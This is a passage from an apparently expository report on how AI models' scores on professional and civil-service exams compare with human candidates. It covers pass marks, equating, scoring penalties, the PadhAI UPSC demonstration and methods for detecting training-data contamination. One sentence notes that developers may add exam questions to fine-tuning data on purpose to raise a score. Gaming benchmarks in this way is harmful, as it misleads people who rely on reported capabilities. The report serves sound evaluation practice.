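This uncertainty about the pass mark made no difference for the strongest models. GPT-5 got 93.4 percent on the exam in American privacy law, which is above every version of the mark. But Llama 3 70B got 81.1 percent, so it passes if the mark is 66 percent and fails if it is 83 percent. As with MedQA, these were practice questions, so even GPT-5's result is not a pass on the real exam.

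### Who the candidates are

Even perfect official results describe only the people who sat the exam. These candidates chose to apply, while others who felt unprepared may have stayed away or postponed. Most candidates have also just spent weeks or months studying for that exam.

Experienced professionals may do worse than exam candidates. In 2014, 1,189 general practitioners in Shanghai's Pudong district took a theory exam, and only managers who opted out and people on leave were excused. *Capacity evaluation for general practitioners in Pudong new area of Shanghai* reports an average score of 57.8 for those aged up to 35 and 44.9 for those over 55, although the oldest group had only 43 people. *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation* reports a similar but much weaker pattern among 161 doctors (a correlation of −0.17 between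 years since graduation and correct answers). Neither study followed the same doctors over time, so the older ones may have learned different material rather than forgotten what they learned. Either way, an evaluator should not assume that a model which beats most candidates would rank lower among experienced practitioners.

Most candidates for a first licence, such as law graduates taking the bar exam, have never practised independently, but the Israeli residents had been treating patients for years. Human candidates can therefore be at quite different stages of their careers, even within one profession.

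The human candidates' stage of training can by itself greatly change how a model ranks against them. *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT answered 47 percent of 207 questions from an American exam for orthopaedic residents. That score put it at the 40th percentile among first-year residents, the 8th among second-years and the 1st among those in their third to fifth years. Reporting only one of these percentiles would be accurate but misleading.

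Candidates' results also change from one sitting to the next. *Performance of ChatGPT in emergency medicine residency exams in Qatar* compared ChatGPT with residents in several sittings. In February 2022, the fourth-year residents averaged 25.9 marks and ChatGPT got 25. In June, ChatGPT got 25 again, but the fourth-years averaged only 18.6. An evaluator who used only one of these sittings would have found ChatGPT either slightly behind the fourth-years or far ahead of them.

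Some candidates are also repeating the exam after failing it, and their share can differ between sittings. Suppose first-time candidates average 70 and repeat candidates average 55. If a share *w* of the candidates are taking the exam for the first time, the overall average is

70*w* + 55(1 − *w*)

Suppose first-time candidates average 70 and repeat candidates average 55 in both July and February. If 800 of the 1,000 candidates in July are first-timers, the overall average is 67. If only 300 of 1,000 are first-timers in February, it falls to 59.5. A model that scores 65 is then below the overall average in July and above it in February, though it is below the first-time average both times. This kind of mixing of first-time and repeat candidates is central to the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

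An evaluator should therefore ask for separate results for first-time and repeat candidates. First-time candidates are the better group for comparing the model with people who have just finished their training, but a claim about everyone who sat the exam has to include repeat candidates.

### How a baseline ages

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, who wrote a standard for reporting AI evaluations, consider human performance a steadier comparison than the latest model's score. It is, but human results can still go out of date.

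Human results most clearly need replacing when the exam itself changes. In July 2026 American jurisdictions began using the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) describes it as a reinvented two-day test that focuses on skills and runs entirely on candidates' own computers. GPT-4's score and the human results used to interpret it come from the old exam, so interpreting a model's score on the new exam requires results from people who took it.

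The first sitting also shows how an accident can distort a baseline. Hardware and configuration problems forced Washington State to cancel its July exam. The state held a makeup exam for 171 candidates on September 3, while others could join the profession without taking it. Those 171 people may differ from the full July group, and they had several more weeks to study, so an evaluator should be wary of treating their results as typical.

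Pass rates and pass marks can change from year to year even when an exam keeps its name and format. Georgia's bar exam pass rate fell from 73.3 percent in July 2025 to 64 percent in July 2026, according to Law360's *Georgia's July Bar Exam Pass Rate Drops to 64%*. A model that outscored 70 percent of the 2025 candidates might, with the same performance, have outscored a larger share of the 2026 candidates. The qualifying marks for India's bar exam fell by three in 2026, according to Wankhade's *AIBE XXI results*, so a model that had missed the previous mark by two would now pass.

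Official results sometimes turn out to be wrong years later. The Arkansas Supreme Court found that 82 people should not have passed the state's bar exam in six sittings between July 2020 and July 2024 (Hill, 2026, *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar*). Anyone who used the original pass lists would have to correct their baseline.

Candidates now also study with the models that evaluators compare them with. *Performance of ChatGPT in Israeli Hebrew Internal Medicine National Residency Exam* (Ozeri, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) described ChatGPT as increasingly common in exam preparation. GPT-3.5 scored only 36.6 percent on that exam, so it could easily have taught candidates wrong answers. Today's models are much better tutors. If they raise candidates' scores, a model that gives the same answers will rank lower among the candidates of 2026 than among those of 2021. Candidates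 may also pick up a model's characteristic mistakes, which would make people and models look more alike.

The size of these effects is hard to estimate because exam bodies do not usually record how candidates prepared. Results from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are the best available record of candidates who prepared without chatbots. But older exams are also the most likely to be in a model's training data, so the evaluator may have to choose between a human baseline unaffected by AI and questions the model was not trained on.

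### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should publish about a human baseline, and gives a minimum requirement and a full-credit requirement for each item. The standard is for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but the same items work for a professional exam.

A report meets the minimum if it states how many people were in the human baseline and what qualifications they had. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited them and describe anything about recruitment that could have biased the sample. For an exam, this means stating the jurisdiction and the sitting, whether the results cover everyone who took it, and how many were repeat candidates.

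A minimal report of the results gives a suitable summary statistic, such as the mean. A full report also gives a measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing the summary statistic, and any important differences between the human test and the model's test. The Israeli researchers' translation of the exam and exclusion of image questions are examples of such differences.

At a minimum, the evaluator should state how much time people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. Full credit also requires stating how long they actually spent on a typical question and how the evaluators motivated them, including the fee and any bonuses for a recruited panel. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group can make the human baseline too low, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

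An evaluator with no human baseline should explain why, offer another point of comparison and state its main uncertainties. Expert judgement is acceptable if the evaluator describes how the experts reached it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a Delphi process, in which a panel works towards agreement over several rounds of judgements. An evaluator using MMLU's 89.8 percent would need to label it as an estimate and identify which parts are guesses.

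Developers have not consistently followed such advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found many of the details reported inconsistently and a few omitted. A newer reporting scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), asks evaluators to pilot the test and calibrate their baselines before running it, while they can still request better data from the exam body.

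For the Israeli psychiatry exam, a usable statement could be this short: "Over 120 runs, GPT-4's median percentile was 74.7 (95% confidence interval 66.2 to 81.0) among all residents who sat the 2022 exam. The residents answered in Hebrew, while GPT-4 answered an English translation without the image questions." The number of psychiatry residents, how much time they had and the share who were repeating the exam should follow.

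## What a pass, a scaled score and a rank mean

A pass mark of 60 percent may reflect a panel's judgement about each question, or it may be fixed regardless of how hard that year's paper is. The cutoff for a government post depends instead on the competition for it.

### How a panel sets a pass mark

Standard setting is how an exam body decides its pass mark. Many bodies use the Angoff method, which the testing researcher William Angoff described in 1971. It relies on a panel of judges, usually members of the profession.

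The judges first agree on a description of a barely competent candidate, someone who only just deserves the licence. Each judge then estimates, for every item on the exam, what share of such candidates would answer it correctly. The exam body averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages. The total, which is the score the panel expects from a barely competent candidate, becomes the proposed pass mark.

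Here is an invented exam with five items and three judges:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 3.05 | 3.15 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

The pass mark is three out of five, or 60 percent. Real panels usually discuss and revise their estimates, often after seeing how candidates did on each item, and the exam body may still adjust the pass mark.

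The judges in the table disagree by only 0.35 of a mark, but on a 200-question exam with the same pattern, Judge B alone would have set the pass mark at 126 and Judge C at 112. A model that scores 118 would fail under the panel's pass mark of 120, but only because of who was on the panel. An evaluator should therefore treat a narrow pass or fail as a close call, even when the exam body has to treat it as final.

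A pass shows only that a model reached the score the judges expected from a borderline candidate. The model may still score well below the average newly licensed professional, and the judges did not estimate how experienced professionals would score.

Item estimates are useful when a model can't take the whole exam. Suppose item 5 has an image and the evaluator leaves it out. The pass mark for the remaining four items is 2.70, or 67.5 percent, which is higher than the original 60 percent because item 5 was the hardest. Keeping the 60 percent mark would make the exam easier to pass. Exam bodies rarely publish the judges' estimates, so an evaluator who plans to drop items should ask for them.

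### Why last year's pass mark doesn't fit this year's paper

A new edition of an exam has new questions, and they may be harder. If the pass mark stayed at 60 percent, candidates in a hard year would need more ability to get the same licence. Equating corrects for this by adjusting scores for difficulty so that they are comparable across editions.

One common way is to repeat some questions from the previous edition. If this year's candidates do as well on the repeated questions as last year's did, the two groups are probably about equally able. Any difference in their scores on the whole paper is then due to one paper being harder than the other.

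| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the repeated questions | 75% | 75% |
| Average on the whole paper | 70% | 66% |
| Equivalent pass mark | 60% | 56% |
| Scaled score for 58% correct | 290 | 310 |

In this invented example, this year's paper is four points harder, so the pass mark drops by four. If the average on the repeated questions had also fallen by four points, a weaker group of candidates would have been the better explanation, and the pass mark would have stayed the same.

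The last row shows scaled scores, which are raw scores converted to the exam's reporting scale. On this scale, the pass mark is 300, and each percentage point above or below it adds or subtracts five points. A raw score of 58 percent was a fail last year but is a pass this year. If a model scored 58 percent on this year's questions, an evaluator who applied last year's 60 percent pass mark would wrongly report a fail.

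Real conversions are often more complicated than adding four points, because one edition may be harder for weak candidates but not for strong ones. The evaluator therefore needs the exam body's conversion table for the edition the model took. Dividing a scaled score by the maximum does not give the percentage of correct answers. The privacy association's passing score of 300 out of 500 does not mean 60 percent correct, and GPT-4's 298 out of 400 on the bar exam is also a scaled score.

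Some exams skip equating and use a fixed percentage as the pass mark. The Korean medical licensing exam, for example, required 60 percent overall in both 2022 and 2023. In *KorMedMCQA-V*, more open models passed the 2023 exam than the 2022 one, but the fixed mark does not show whether the 2023 exam was simply easier.

### Several minimums at once

Most of the exams in KMMLU-Pro use the rule of 40 percent in every subject and 60 percent on average. Suppose one of them has 80 questions in one subject and 20 in another:

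| | Large subject | Small subject | All questions correct | Average of the two subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 77% | 61.3% | Fail |
| Model B | 52 of 80 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 64% | 62.5% | Pass |

Model A answers 13 more questions correctly but fails because of the small subject. One more correct answer in that subject would have raised its score there to 40 percent, and it would have passed.

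A minimum score in a subject with few questions also makes the result depend more on luck. A model that answers half of such questions correctly on average would score seven or fewer out of 20 about 13 percent of the time. If it averages 60 percent, the chance of scoring that low falls to about 2 percent. Running the model several times on the same 20 questions doesn't remove this risk, because the score still depends partly on which questions the examiners chose.

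Models with similar accuracy on KMMLU-Pro passed quite different numbers of exams when Hong and colleagues tested them in 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | Exams passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 77.7% | 12 |
| o3 | 73.6% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 4 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, reasoning mode | 67.7% | 6 |

(The figures of 79.55 percent for o1 and 78.49 for Claude, which also appear in the study, average KMMLU-Pro with KMMLU-Redux. KMMLU-Redux has no pass rules, so the table leaves it out.)

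Hong and colleagues attribute the difference between o1 and Claude to balance across subjects, and the scores on each exam partly support this. Claude passed every exam except the judicial scrivener and public accountant exams. It scored 78.9 percent on the latter, so a subject minimum must have caused the failure. o1 failed the same two exams, the bar exam and one other. Whichever exam that other one was, o1 scored above 60 percent on it, so a subject minimum is again the likely reason.

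The bar exam, unlike the others, has no fixed pass mark. Korea passes only a certain proportion of candidates, those who score highest, so the exam is partly a competition. Hong and colleagues used a typical cutoff of 900 marks out of 1,660, or 54.2 percent, which works out to 82 correct answers on the benchmark's 150 questions. Claude got 84 right in its reasoning mode and 80 without it, and o1 got 74. Claude's extra pass here had nothing to do with balance. It also depends on a cutoff from an exam whose 1,660 marks include written answers, while the benchmark has only multiple-choice questions.

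India's chartered accountancy exams similarly require 40 percent in each paper and 50 percent across a group of papers. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) used both marks as benchmarks for models from 2024 and early 2025. Mistral Large answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly at the Foundation level, 46.6 percent at the Intermediate level and 38.5 percent at the Final level. Its first two scores are above the 40 percent mark for a single paper but below the 50 percent mark for a group.

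In medicine, newer models score far above such marks. In February 2026, *KorMedMCQA-V* applied the Korean medical exam's rules to five proprietary models, and all five passed both the 2022 and 2023 editions. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 98 percent in the largest part of the 2022 exam. The smaller GPT-5 mini got 95.2 percent in the largest part of the 2023 exam and 70 percent in the opening block of 20 questions, where the minimum is 40 percent. For models this strong, the pass rules no longer change the outcome. They would still matter in law and accountancy if current models scored as unevenly there as their 2025 predecessors did.

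### Competing for a post: India's civil-service exam

India's Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) recruits senior administrators, diplomats and police officers through one of the most competitive exams in the world. The exam's three stages are the prelims, the mains and the personality test.

| Stage | What candidates do | What the marks are for |
|---|---|---|
| Prelims, general studies | 100 multiple-choice questions, 200 marks | Deciding who goes on to the mains |
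| Prelims, aptitude | 80 multiple-choice questions, 200 marks | Candidates need 33 percent, and higher marks make no difference |
| Mains | Written papers, including an essay; 1,750 marks count | Deciding who gets an interview, and most of the final rank |
| Personality test | Interview, 275 marks | The rest of the final rank |

Roughly 580,000 people sat the prelims in June 2024. About 14,600 of them went on to the mains, about 2,800 reached the interview, and about 1,000 were recommended for a post. The numbers change little from year to year. *UPSC CSE and IFS Prelims Result 2026 Declared* (Gowri, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 people qualified for the mains in 2026, including candidates for the forest service, who take the same prelims.

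UPSC uses the number of vacancies to decide how many candidates to admit to the mains, and their marks determine the cutoff. The coaching firm Legacy IAS's *UPSC Prelims Answer Key 2025 PDF* gives the 2025 cutoff for the General category, which has no reserved posts, as 92.66 out of 200. Only about one candidate in 40 gets through. The cutoff is as low as 46 percent because the paper is hard and marks are deducted for wrong answers, whereas in a licensing exam the same cutoff might suggest a lenient examiner.

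Such a cutoff changes with the number of vacancies and the strength of the candidates, so an evaluator should report the model's marks and the year of the exam as well as whether the model cleared the cutoff.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Each correct answer in the general studies paper earns two marks, a wrong answer loses a third of that, and a blank costs nothing, as Godara (2025), in *Detailed analysis of UPSC Prelims Answer key 2025*, explains. With *c* correct answers and *w* wrong ones, the score is

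2*c* − (2/3)*w*

The penalty makes a blind guess worth zero marks on average. With four options, a guess has a one-in-four chance of earning two marks and a three-in-four chance of losing two-thirds of a mark. A candidate who can rule out one option gains about 0.22 marks on average by guessing.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian law-school entrance exams, which have a different penalty. A correct answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses a quarter of a mark. A blind guess among four options therefore gains about 0.06 marks on average, so candidates have no reason to leave a question blank. The study stated the penalty in the prompt, so the models were given the same rule as human candidates.

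When wrong answers are penalised, the number of correct answers isn't enough to tell whether a model cleared the cutoff. In March 2023, India Today reported that an early version of ChatGPT had answered 54 of 100 questions correctly on the 2022 general studies paper, and treated this as a failure. *PadhAI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Compared for UPSC* (Mishra, 2026) points out that India Today did not report how many of the other 46 were wrong and how many were blank. ChatGPT's score could have been anywhere from 77.3, if all 46 were wrong, to 108, if all were blank. A score of 108 would have cleared the 2025 cutoff by more than 15 marks.

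A model that answers every question needs at least 60 correct answers to beat the 2025 cutoff, because 60 right and 40 wrong give 93.3 marks, while 59 right and 41 wrong give 90.7.

### The PadhAI demonstration

The best-known AI result on this exam came on 16 June 2024, the day of that year's prelims. The makers of PadhAI, an Indian exam-preparation app, had it answer the general studies paper in a Delhi hotel in front of teachers, other guests from the exam world and journalists. According to ThePrint's *IITian built an AI bot that scored 175 in UPSC prelims*, it attempted 94 of the 100 questions and scored between 170 and 185 marks, depending on which coaching firm's answer key was used. ChatGPT got 75 on the same paper.

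The headline figure of 175 marks implies about 89 correct answers. If *c* of the 94 answers were correct, then 94 − *c* were wrong, and

2*c* − (2/3)(94 − *c*) = 175

which gives *c* = 89.1. With 89 right and five wrong, the score is 174.7. The same calculation gives about 87 correct answers for 170 marks and 93 for 185, so the choice of key made a difference of about six questions. ChatGPT's 75 marks correspond to about 53 correct answers if it attempted everything.

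Mahesh Singh, a candidate in ThePrint's article who had prepared for two years, attempted 78 questions and expected 101 marks, or about 57 correct answers. Singh thought this would be enough for the mains. As a rough comparison, PadhAI got about 32 more questions right than Singh's estimate implies.

The demonstration had some strengths. Candidates had only just finished the paper, so the questions could hardly have been in PadhAI's training data. The company also live-streamed the event and published the answers, according to *AI app scores 170 out of 200 in UPSC prelims-2024* (2024), a report from the news agency PTI carried by Udayavani. The weaknesses of the unofficial keys hardly matter for the main result, because a system that scores 170 on the least favourable key would almost certainly have cleared a cutoff that is usually below 100.

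The claim about rank is much weaker. The company's release said the score put PadhAI "in the top 10 nationally, if not rank 1", and its chief executive called the score the highest in ten years. But UPSC publishes no national ranking for the prelims, and on the afternoon of the exam nobody knew what the other candidates had scored. Clearing the cutoff would show that PadhAI was in roughly the top 2 or 3 percent of the about 580,000 people who sat the paper, but not that it was in the top ten.

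Strictly speaking, PadhAI did not pass the prelims either, because the reported score covers only the general studies paper. Candidates must also score at least 33 percent on the aptitude paper, which tests comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic. A strong system would probably reach that mark, but the company reported no result. The demonstration also did not include the essays and the interview, which decide the final rank.

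Conditions also differed between PadhAI and the candidates. PadhAI took under seven minutes, while candidates have two hours. Its makers said they had trained it on UPSC material and updated it continually with news, which helps on a paper with many questions about current affairs. Its score is best read as that of a specialised product. ChatGPT's score on the same day suggests that a general-purpose chatbot of 2024 was far behind.

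The company has since become more careful. Mishra's article, published on PadhAI's website in August 2026, says the score covered one objective paper and did not prove a rank or a selection. It advises readers not to state as fact that PadhAI beat every human, because no official prelims ranking supports this. It also lists a recalculation with the official key as unresolved, although the answers were public and someone could presumably have done it much earlier.

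### Whose answer key?

The official answer key for the May 2025 prelims came out in 2026, about a year after the exam, and coaching firms published their own keys in the meantime. An evaluator who wants a quick result has to use one of these unofficial keys, some of which now come from AI. PadhAI published an "AI powered" key for the 2025 paper. At a rival firm, an AI model solves the paper and experts then review its solutions, according to SuperKalam's *UPSC Prelims 2025 Analysis*.

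This makes the comparison circular, because if a model and the AI behind the key make the same mistake, the key marks it as correct. Human reviewers will catch some of these errors, but probably fewer than if they had solved the questions without seeing an answer. There is no sign that the three firms whose keys PadhAI used in 2024 made them this way. For any later result, the evaluator should find out how the firm made its key and recalculate the score once the official key is published.

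Even official answer keys can be disputed. In August 2026, four candidates told India's Central Administrative Tribunal that errors in eight general studies questions could affect scores by more than 16 marks (Lalitha, 2026, *CAT notice to UPSC over 8 disputed questions in prelims exam*). The tribunal gave UPSC until October 8 to reply. A difference of 16 marks could decide the result for a system that scores 90 but would hardly matter for one that scores 175.

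### Later tests on UPSC questions

Researchers have since used UPSC questions in benchmarks, but they report accuracy instead of marks. *IndicEval* (2026) compared models answering directly with the same models reasoning step by step. The table adds the marks each model would get if it answered every question on a general studies paper with the same accuracy.

| Model and language | Direct answers | Equivalent marks | Step-by-step reasoning | Equivalent marks |
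|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 87.0% | 165 | 89.0% | 171 |
| Llama 3 70B, English | 67.0% | 112 | 80.0% | 147 |
| Llama 3 70B, Hindi | 39.5% | 39 | 68.6% | 116 |

On this conversion, Llama 3 70B comfortably clears the 2025 cutoff in English. In Hindi, it falls more than 50 marks short when it answers directly but passes when it reasons first. Reasoning first raises its Hindi accuracy by 29 percentage points. Because wrong answers are penalized, its marks rise by more, 77 out of 200, or 39 percent of the total.

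The equivalent marks are only a guide, because the benchmark's questions may not have the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the 2025 paper. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, comes close to what the specialised PadhAI scored in 2024. It is also several generations behind Google's current models, so the cutoff is no longer a demanding test for the best systems.

Another benchmark, *ParamBench* (2025), uses official papers and answer keys from the 2011 to 2024 prelims, which avoids the problem with coaching firms' answers. It takes questions from only six subjects and combines them with questions from an exam for university teachers, all in Hindi. A model's overall score can't be converted into prelims marks, because no candidate has sat that combination of questions.

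### Korean and Chinese civil-service questions

Korea screens applicants for its higher civil-service grades with the Public Service Aptitude Test, which has papers on verbal reasoning, data interpretation and judgement in practical situations. Applicants for the senior grade also sit a paper on the constitution. They need at least 60 percent to pass it, but a higher mark does not improve their rank, which depends on the aptitude papers.

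*CLIcK* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,995 questions about Korean language and culture, includes 168 constitution questions from this exam but none from the aptitude papers. Another 203 questions, on Korean language and history, come from the exam for grade 9, the entry level of the civil service. A model that answered all 168 constitution questions correctly would have shown that it could clear the 60 percent minimum, but it could not be ranked among the applicants, because the aptitude papers determine the ranking.

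In tests run in autumn 2023, open models answered about 10 to 50 percent of CLIcK's questions correctly. GPT-3.5 did better but ranked only around the 11th percentile of Korean test-takers, compared with the top 13 percent on the American SAT. CLIcK draws on six exams with different kinds of candidates, including foreigners learning Korean, so this percentile does not show how GPT-3.5 would rank among applicants for government posts. Later models have done much better on Korean civil-service questions, as o1-preview's results on KoGEM showed.

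LogiQA, published in 2020, is a set of 8,678 questions from China's national civil-service exam. Each question gives a short passage and asks which of four conclusions follows from it, or which statement would weaken the argument. In the exam, these questions are part of a timed aptitude paper that also covers arithmetic, data and general knowledge, and candidates write essays in a separate paper. Candidates compete for particular posts, and only a few for each post reach the interview. The score needed for a popular post in Beijing can therefore be far higher than the score needed for a remote one in the same year.

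A LogiQA score can't be compared with any of these cutoffs, because the benchmark covers only the logic questions and the cutoffs apply to a candidate's total score. Its human baseline of 86 percent comes from postgraduate students whom the researchers recruited, so a model that scores 90 percent has outscored those students on logic questions, but its rank among people applying for the posts is unknown.

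## Checking whether the model has already seen the questions

Outscoring 90 percent of candidates is little evidence of a model's ability if the questions and answers were in its training data. Exam bodies keep each exam secret until candidates sit it, so most of the questions are new to them. An evaluator who gives a model last year's exam can't assume the questions are new to the model and has to look for signs of contamination.

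### How exam questions reach a model

The most direct way for exam questions to enter a model's training data is through official publication. Poland's Centre of Medical Examination publishes its past questions. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used scripts to extract questions and answer keys from exam PDFs, and a company gathering training data can do the same.

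Other people then copy the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists benchmark files, blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the routes into training data. Preparation sites reword old questions and add explanations, and candidates reconstruct questions from memory on forums. Developers may also include exam questions, by accident or on purpose to raise a score, in the smaller datasets they use to fine-tune a model after its main training.

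Lasik and colleagues point out that the Polish questions are much easier to find than their answers, and a model that has seen only the question gains less than one that has also seen the answer. A model may also have seen the questions in translation. Poland's final exams for medical and dental graduates also exist in English, so a search for the Polish wording would miss the English copy.

A model with live web search can find the question and the answer key during the test, even if it never saw the exam in training. None of the checks below would detect this, so the evaluator has to turn search off.

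### Remembering a question and knowing the subject

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reproduces a practice question about a long-time smoker who becomes breathless after starting eyedrops for glaucoma. The cause is timolol, a drug that can narrow the airways. A model that learned this from a pharmacology textbook should also know not to give timolol to a young man with asthma. If it had only memorized the question, it might link the wording to "timolol" and give the same answer when asked which of the listed drugs is safe.

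The exam is meant to reward learning from the textbook, but we can't clearly separate that from memorising the questions, because a model may have seen a question that differs from the exam's only in the patient's age. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call memorisation a spectrum in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, their 2023 critique of GPT-4's exam scores. They argue that even a model that hasn't seen an exact copy has seen close examples, and can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs.

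Human candidates practise on past papers too, often on thousands of questions, and nobody discounts their scores for it. A model that has trained on the papers from 2015 to 2024 and then takes the 2025 paper has prepared in roughly the same way, although it may retain the wording of far more questions than a person could.

The parallel fails if the model has also trained on the 2025 paper. An exam body would disqualify a candidate who had obtained that paper in advance. The questions sample a much larger subject, and a score on them is informative only if it predicts how the candidate would do on questions the examiners left out.

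### Matching word sequences

Evaluators have four main ways to look for contamination.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The exam and a large body of text | The share of questions with a copy in that text | Reworded or translated copies, and copies kept elsewhere |
| Completion | Part of a question | How closely the model reproduces the rest | Questions the model recognises but can't recite |
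| Alteration | Original and changed questions | The change in accuracy | Memory that survives the change |
| Comparison by date | Exams from before and after the training cutoff | The difference in accuracy | Memory hidden by an easier new exam |

Text matching usually compares short sequences of words or characters. Reddy M and Karmakar lowercase a question, remove the punctuation and list every run of eight words. They flag the question if more than 30 percent of these runs appear in web search results and the correct answer appears there too.

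Take an invented question: "A worker dismissed on 3 March wants to challenge the dismissal. How many months does she have to file a claim?" It has 21 words. The first run covers words 1 to 8, the second covers words 2 to 9, and the last covers words 14 to 21, which makes 14 runs. Suppose a preparation site has a copy with the correct answer, but has changed a word or two:

| Copy on the site | Matching runs | Share | Flagged? |
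|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 14 of 14 | 100% | Yes |
| "contest" replaces "challenge" | 6 of 14 | 43% | Yes |
| "bring" also replaces "file" | 3 of 14 | 21% | No |

The first change breaks eight runs, the second to the ninth, because they all contain the ninth word, "challenge". The second change breaks three more. Replacing two words with synonyms is therefore enough to hide from the check a question that any candidate would recognise at once.

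OpenAI used a stricter form of matching for GPT-4's exams. It removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random pieces of 50 characters from each question and looked for them in the training data. The invented question has 88 characters after this removal, and every 50-character piece includes at least part of "challenge", so changing that one word would have prevented any match. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle because changed names or numbers could defeat it.

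Three random pieces can also miss a partial copy of a longer question. If a share *m* of the possible pieces match the training data, the chance of picking at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *m*)³

This is 87.5 percent when half the pieces match but only 27 percent when a tenth do.

Other methods use more of the question or tolerate small changes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes a 50-character piece starting at each word and classes a question as clean if fewer than 20 percent of the pieces match, dirty if at least 80 percent do, and suspicious in between. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows words to be replaced, added or left out, and lists 36 benchmark questions that only this softer search flagged. One match is a statement that charges flow in one direction in a direct-current circuit, which could come from any physics textbook. If the matching is loose enough, it starts to flag text that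 only shares a subject with the question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there is no objective point at which two texts become too similar.

A match does not prove that the model benefited, either. OpenAI flagged 39 percent of the LSAT multiple-choice questions as matches, but GPT-4 got 64.1 percent of those right, compared with 83.6 percent of the rest. The flagged questions were probably harder, or the match came from a passage that the question quotes. In a set of 1,080 questions from a medical self-assessment programme, GPT-4 got 73.0 percent of the flagged questions right and 75.1 percent of the others.

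### Why a clean search says little about a private corpus

OpenAI could search its own training data, but outside evaluators usually have to search the web or a public collection of text. Hong and colleagues did this and found no matches for their Korean licensing questions. Such a result shows only that the questions are absent from the text searched. The developer may have trained on a different crawl of the web, or on books and question banks that it licensed. According to Nori and colleagues, GPT-4's training data included privately licensed material.

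Finding an exam question on the public web is a reason to suspect that the model has seen it, although the question may never have entered the training data. Finding no match is only weak reassurance. If half of an exam is in a question bank that the developer has licensed for training and no public site has copied, even a perfect search of the public web would miss that half, although the model had seen it.

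Even the developer's own check can be incomplete. OpenAI searched GPT-4's main training data for the exam questions but did not explicitly check the smaller dataset it later used to train the model on human feedback, where it considered a match unlikely.

Small samples weaken the evidence further. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of Iranian medical residency exams, reports searching the web for exact matches to fewer than 50 questions and finding none for most of them. Even if a search for 50 randomly chosen questions found nothing, up to about 6 percent of the exam's questions could still be online.

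### Asking the model to complete a question

A completion test needs no access to the training data. Nori and colleagues split each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half and had it generate a continuation as long as the second. They counted the continuation as a near-exact match if they would have to change fewer than 5 percent of its characters to turn it into the real text.

When the method was applied to SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4 reproduced the questions with 99 percent overlap 17 percent of the time. On two sets of official USMLE practice material, the overlap never reached 50 percent.

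Nori and colleagues describe the test as having high precision but unknown recall. A long, nearly exact continuation is hard to explain without memorization, but failing to produce one does not show that the question was new to the model. The model may have memorized that the breathless smoker was taking timolol but not how many cigarettes she smoked. Nori and colleagues also argue that the USMLE material was unlikely to be in the training data because it was behind a paywall. The self-assessments they bought were behind a paywall, but they downloaded the sample exam from a public website.

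Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a less literal version on 12 models in September 2026. They showed each model only the answer options from a medical question and asked it to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether the reconstruction matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8 percent of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3 percent.

Models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points with the options shown and 14.5 points without them. Memory could explain the gap, but easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. A good medical student given a list of four glaucoma drugs might guess, without having seen the question, that it is about side effects. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore treat reconstruction only as a proxy for memory.

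The results limit how many of the correct answers memory could explain. Each model correctly answered but couldn't reconstruct between 55.9 and 71.0 percent of the questions. The models may still have remembered some of these, because a model can recognise a question it can't reproduce.

Any such test needs a control, meaning questions the model cannot have seen. Lasik and colleagues used the Data Contamination Quiz, in which a model tries to pick out a question's original wording from among altered versions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated contamination was 17.5 to 18.0 percent on Polish exams from 2015. It was still 13.5 to 18.0 percent on exams from 2026, which took place after Meta released the model. Most or all of the 2015 figure is therefore probably background noise, which would have looked like contamination without the 2026 exams for comparison.

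### Changing the questions: the software-testing exams

If a model relies on remembered wording, changing the wording should lower its score. In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that ChatGPT's answers to an MBA exam problem varied with small changes in phrasing, as VentureBeat reported. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article soon replied that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's version correctly every time.

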